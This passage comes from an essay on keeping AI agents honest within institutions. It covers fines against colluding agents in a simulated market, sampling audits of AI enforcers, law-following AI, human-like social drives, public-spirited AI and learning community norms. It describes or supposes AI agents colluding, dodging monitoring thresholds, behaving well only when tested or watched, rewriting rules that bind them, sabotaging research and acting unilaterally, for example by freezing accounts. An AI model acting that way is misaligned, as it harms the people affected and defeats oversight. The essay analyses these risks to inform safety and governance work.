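The written ban made no reliable difference. When both firms used GPT-5 Mini, they colluded more with the ban than without it, though each condition had only 15 runs. An explicit ban did reduce cheating in the die-rolling experiments, so written rules can help. They seem to be weak when the agents' main task is to maximise profit and disobedience goes unpunished.

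Penalties worked much better, but they required frequent enforcement. Over the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. Only nine runs had no enforcement.

The result may also overstate how much competition returned. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the sales of each product were, and the Oracle used both measures to decide when to open a case. Firms could have learned to avoid those two signs while still holding back output. Their total profit fell by 16 per cent, which suggests that they competed more, but profit was measured after fines. The firms also received a notice about their standing every round, and these reminders may explain some of the effect. The researchers warn that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and that a market of two firms leaves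 out much of what real firms can do.

### When the enforcers are AI systems too

The Oracle in this market was an ordinary program that compared numbers with thresholds, so nobody could bribe or persuade it. A program this simple could do the job because the market reported exact quantities, whereas a tax office has to judge whether a restaurant's invoice is genuine. If a language model makes that judgement, other agents can try to deceive or recruit it, and the office again needs someone to check the model.

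People could recheck a random sample of the AI enforcer's decisions. If they recheck 2 per cent, an enforcer that wrongly clears 100 fraudulent claims has about an 87 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked, but an enforcer that clears a single enormous fraud has only a 2 per cent chance. Random checks are therefore good at exposing routine corruption, but not an AI that cheats only once, on a very large claim. The office would do better to have people examine every very large payment and a sample of the rest.

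The problem grows when AI systems also help make the rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder delegates work to AI agents. One agent collects data from websites and may break the law in doing so, which makes it in practice a subject of law. It may also use the law by signing a contract to buy data or asking a court to enforce one. Other AI systems may draft statutes, help write judgments or decide which offenders to pursue. An AI that can influence the rules that apply to it could make them more lenient. Kolt's example is an AI loosening cryptocurrency regulations that restrict its own transactions.

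AI systems are already helping to write rules. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the councillor who proposed it revealed this to his colleagues only after the vote. Anthropic acknowledges several Claude models as contributors to the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. Neither case suggests that an AI was pursuing its own interests. But the Porto Alegre case shows that a human vote is a weak safeguard if the voters don't know what to look for.

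If nobody can exploit an institution, people may also be unable to resist it. Kolt points out that police and regulators have never had enough staff to punish every minor offence, but that AI could enable them to. People who wanted to challenge an unjust law might then face penalties before they could get to court. A company or government that controlled the enforcement system would have more power over everyone else than any police force has had. AI systems could also change rules faster than people could learn them, so even citizens who wanted to obey would not know how.

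### Following the law without a penalty

Kolt contrasts two views of why people obey the law, and these closely match the two accounts of social order. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a bad man would, caring only about the consequences. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied, in effect, that this leaves out people who take an "internal point of view", meaning they treat the law as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct.

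Penalties may not work well on a very capable AI, even if it is as calculating as Holmes's bad man. Its developer may not want to build in penalties that reduce its earnings, people may be unable to switch it off, and nobody knows which losses it would care about. It could also do harm while obeying the letter of the law. Schneier imagines an AI that knows every financial regulation and aims to make as much money as legally possible. It would probably find loopholes that people had never noticed, and perhaps some they couldn't understand.

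In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for tell them not to. They call an agent that would break the law for its employer an "AI henchman" and are especially worried about governments using them. The law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. A law-following agent in a tax office would refuse to erase a minister's debt, as an honest clerk would, even if no one was likely to find out.

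This proposal has a good answer to who chooses the norms. Legislatures and courts have already chosen them, through a process that citizens can see and influence, so a company doesn't have to decide what counts as good behaviour. But laws can be unjust. In 1850 the United States Congress required officials, and ordinary citizens if called upon, to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Many northerners refused, but an AI that always obeyed the law would have complied. A ruler who controls the legislature can also make his orders legal before he gives them.

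There is little evidence that developers can build such agents. Kolt mentions unpublished tests of whether agents commit insider trading, deceive customers or infringe copyright, and says that telling an agent to comply helps in some cases. He doubts that such tests will be reliable for more capable systems, which may recognise a test and behave better during it. An agent that passes may also obey only because somebody told it to, so a test of behaviour can't establish that it has anything like Hart's internal point of view.

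### Building a human-like motive

Byrnes would go further and try to give AI systems something like the drives he thinks make people follow norms. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that somebody has built a machine that learns the way the human brain does. The machine is capable but pursues only its reward, and its builders ask him what to reward. Nobody can test his answer directly, because no such machine exists.

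Byrnes would copy only some human drives into AI. Besides Approval Reward, he wants what he calls Sympathy Reward, which makes a person feel good when a friend feels good. He would leave out spite and the pleasure of provoking an enemy. An AI with sympathy alone might drug everyone, because it would care only about people's pleasure. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI proud to respect people's wishes. But if sympathy is too strong, the AI might gradually shift society's norms until drugging people became acceptable, and Byrnes doesn't know the right balance.

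To build these drives, programmers would need to do three things:

- They would have to find the AI's internal concepts of human emotions, so that the reward could depend on them. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI learn such concepts by watching people and then searching for them inside it.
- They would have to make sure the AI used those concepts when it dealt with people, perhaps with detectors for faces and speech.
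- They would have to connect those thoughts to reward. Watching videos might be enough for sympathy, but approval would require conversations with people who could judge the AI.

Each step could go wrong. The AI might treat people as most people treat bacteria, or waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. An AI that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, since seeming honest earns the approval. Byrnes therefore prefers the less direct route of rewarding the AI for resolving its own confusion. He hopes it would then come to admire people who explain things clearly, and later take pride in being like them. He thinks his own honesty developed this way, but admits he is still hazy about how it works.

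Two dilemmas remain unsolved. Suppose that programmers teach an AI honesty by labelling examples of honest and dishonest accounts. If they keep correcting it with new labels, they will eventually mislabel new kinds of transaction, and the AI will learn the mistakes. If they stop, the AI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. The other dilemma is whether to fix some of an AI's values permanently. Leaving them open to change makes the AI unpredictable, but fixing them prevents it from ever correcting a moral mistake and may make it behave badly in a world its builders didn't foresee. Byrnes tentatively prefers continued correction and values that can change, mainly because people already live with the risks of both.

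His next step is to study how innate drives of different strengths produce different personalities, since some people are much more honest than others. He has a modest first job in mind for the AI, which is to read, think about how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and tell people what it concludes, even if they don't want to hear it. He expects this plan to fail but likes the alternatives even less. Even if it worked, it would produce an honest adviser with no power to act, and an AI that ran a tax office would face temptations that such an adviser wouldn't.

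### Refusing and volunteering

On the motivational account, order also depends on people who speak up when nobody has asked them to. A clerk who refuses to steal but does nothing else does little to stop a colleague who steals. AI systems that only refuse unlawful orders would therefore replace only part of what human staff do.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* that AI systems should sometimes act for the benefit of society without being asked. For example, an AI that helps to plan a housing development might warn about flooding and suggest better drainage, and one that works on a government purchase might point out a danger to the public. In a tax office, an AI might report that a confusing form was costing thousands of pensioners their refunds.

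Forethought gives another reason, which applies even to people who want only obedience from AI. A language model learns from descriptions of many kinds of people, so training it to do whatever it's told, with no concern for anyone else, might push it towards imitating a sociopath. Forethought is unsure how strong this argument is and hasn't tested it.

For an AI, acting unprompted is riskier than refusing a task. Suppose that one tax claim in a thousand is fraudulent, and that an AI correctly identifies 99 per cent of both fraudulent and honest claims. Out of 100,000 claims, it would flag 99 fraudulent ones and 999 honest ones. If it tells a supervisor, she can check which are which. If it freezes the claimants' bank accounts because it thinks this is best for society, hundreds of honest taxpayers lose access to their money. A refusal can also do harm, but it usually leaves people free to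 do the job another way.

An AI that wants a better society might also decide it could achieve one faster by taking control. Forethought mainly proposes training habits, such as mentioning serious risks, rather than giving the AI a general goal of improving the world. These habits would apply only in particular circumstances and would rank below rules against deceiving people or escaping their control. Developers could also put the habits in a model's written instructions, where people can read and change them. Forethought accepts that each precaution would lose some of the benefits; for example, a habit that applies only in familiar circumstances may not appear in an unexpected emergency.

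Making an AI public-spirited also makes its misbehavior harder to interpret. If an obedient AI sabotages a research project, its developer knows that something is badly wrong. If a public-spirited AI does the same, it might have believed the research was dangerous. A strict ban on sabotage would make the act a clear violation, but investigators would still have to work out whether the motive was good. For this reason, Forethought suggests that companies might use more obedient systems to develop the next generation of AI, where sabotage would be most dangerous, and release the public-spirited ones to everyone else.

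Forethought would limit these habits to behaviour that hardly anyone objects to, and would have companies publish them. An AI should not, for example, try to expand or restrict access to abortion. This limit is sensible for flood warnings but less helpful in a constitutional crisis, when people disagree about which side is defending the law. A company would still have to decide what its AI should do then, and every copy would follow that decision. Kolt worries about the same concentration in law, where a few models could draft, interpret and enforce the rules with the same assumptions.

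### Learning how a community judges

In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025), an economist and legal scholar, objects to giving AI systems any fixed list of values. She thinks people keep order by constantly working out together what is acceptable, both in courts and parliaments and in arguments about who left the milk out in the office kitchen. A visitor to an unfamiliar community can usually learn its rules by watching, and she wants AI systems to have the same ability, which she calls normative competence.

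Hadfield recommends that AI systems learn a community's norms by watching what people punish. Actions alone are a poor guide to those norms, because most of what people do is neither required nor forbidden. Members of a group also need to predict one another's punishments, so they look to an authority, such as a council of elders or a supreme court, that they know everyone else consults. She criticises attempts to govern an AI with a written constitution alone, since phrases such as "due process" mean little until an institution settles disputes about them. AI systems would need new digital institutions to tell them how a community's rules apply to what they are about to do.

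When she gave the talk, her laboratory was testing whether AI agents that paid special attention to punishment and authority would fit into a new group more easily. Some of the groups had "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare but let newcomers see whether people enforce rules at all. She did not report any results.

Her approach reduces a company's need to choose one set of norms for the whole world and lets AI systems adapt when norms change. But a newcomer that learned from punishment in Serpico's police department would have learned to take payoffs. It would need to recognise that the courts had more authority than the officers around it, and in a country with corrupt courts even that might not be enough.

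Knowing a community's norms is also different from caring about them. A skilled swindler understands what people will punish and uses that knowledge to avoid punishment. Normative competence therefore helps both remedies but can't replace either. An AI that wanted to behave well would need this competence to know how, but one that only wanted to avoid penalties would still need a reliable enforcer or a better motive.

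### Combining the remedies

The obvious way to combine the two remedies is to train AI systems to be honest and supervise them anyway. Suppose that after training, one agent in a hundred would still steal, and that the controls miss one theft in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, one agent in a thousand gets away with theft. But an agent that has hidden its aims from its developer is probably good at hiding them from auditors too. If the controls miss half the thefts by such agents, one agent in 200 gets away with theft. That is still better than either remedy alone, but it only halves the rate of successful theft under training alone.

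Pierucci and colleagues suggest a closer combination, in which agents first work under rules that make honesty profitable and developers then train a new model to imitate the agents that complied. Aristotle similarly hoped that good laws would form good habits. Nobody has tested whether this approach works for AI. The new model would also learn which institution it was working under, so it might behave well only where it recognised an effective one. Researchers could test this by putting the model in a similar market with no Oracle and seeing whether it still competed fairly.

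How much to spend on supervision depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the chance that an AI is dishonest. Suppose supervising its AI agents costs an office 2 million a year and prevents 80 per cent of whatever they try to steal. If dishonest agents could steal 100 million, supervision pays for itself when the chance of dishonesty is above 2.5 per cent. If they could steal only 5 million, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. An office can therefore sensibly trust an AI to answer letters but not to make large payments alone.

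If people supervise a trustworthy AI too strictly, they lose time and money and may miss warnings it would have given, but they can usually relax the rules later. If they trust an AI that turns out to be dishonest, they may be able to remove it, but not if it already controls the payments, the records and the police. This difference favours giving an AI narrow powers at first and extending them slowly, particularly since nobody yet has a reliable test of an AI's motives.

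A completely obedient AI would serve even a ruler who wanted to close a parliament. A designer who distrusts both the AI and its owner therefore needs to put outside controls on the AI and build it to refuse some orders, whoever gives them.

Strict supervision might also make AI systems less cooperative, as it sometimes does with people. None of the experiments on collusion, common pots and contracts tested whether supervision weakened an agent's willingness to cooperate without it. A model that imitates human writing might respond to distrust as a resentful worker would. Another might feel no resentment but, like Byrnes's robot, behave well only when watched. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that penalties reduced collusion, but they kept the penalties in force until the end. Researchers could run the same market with fines for 30 rounds and without them for the next 20, then compare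 the firms with others that had never faced a fine.
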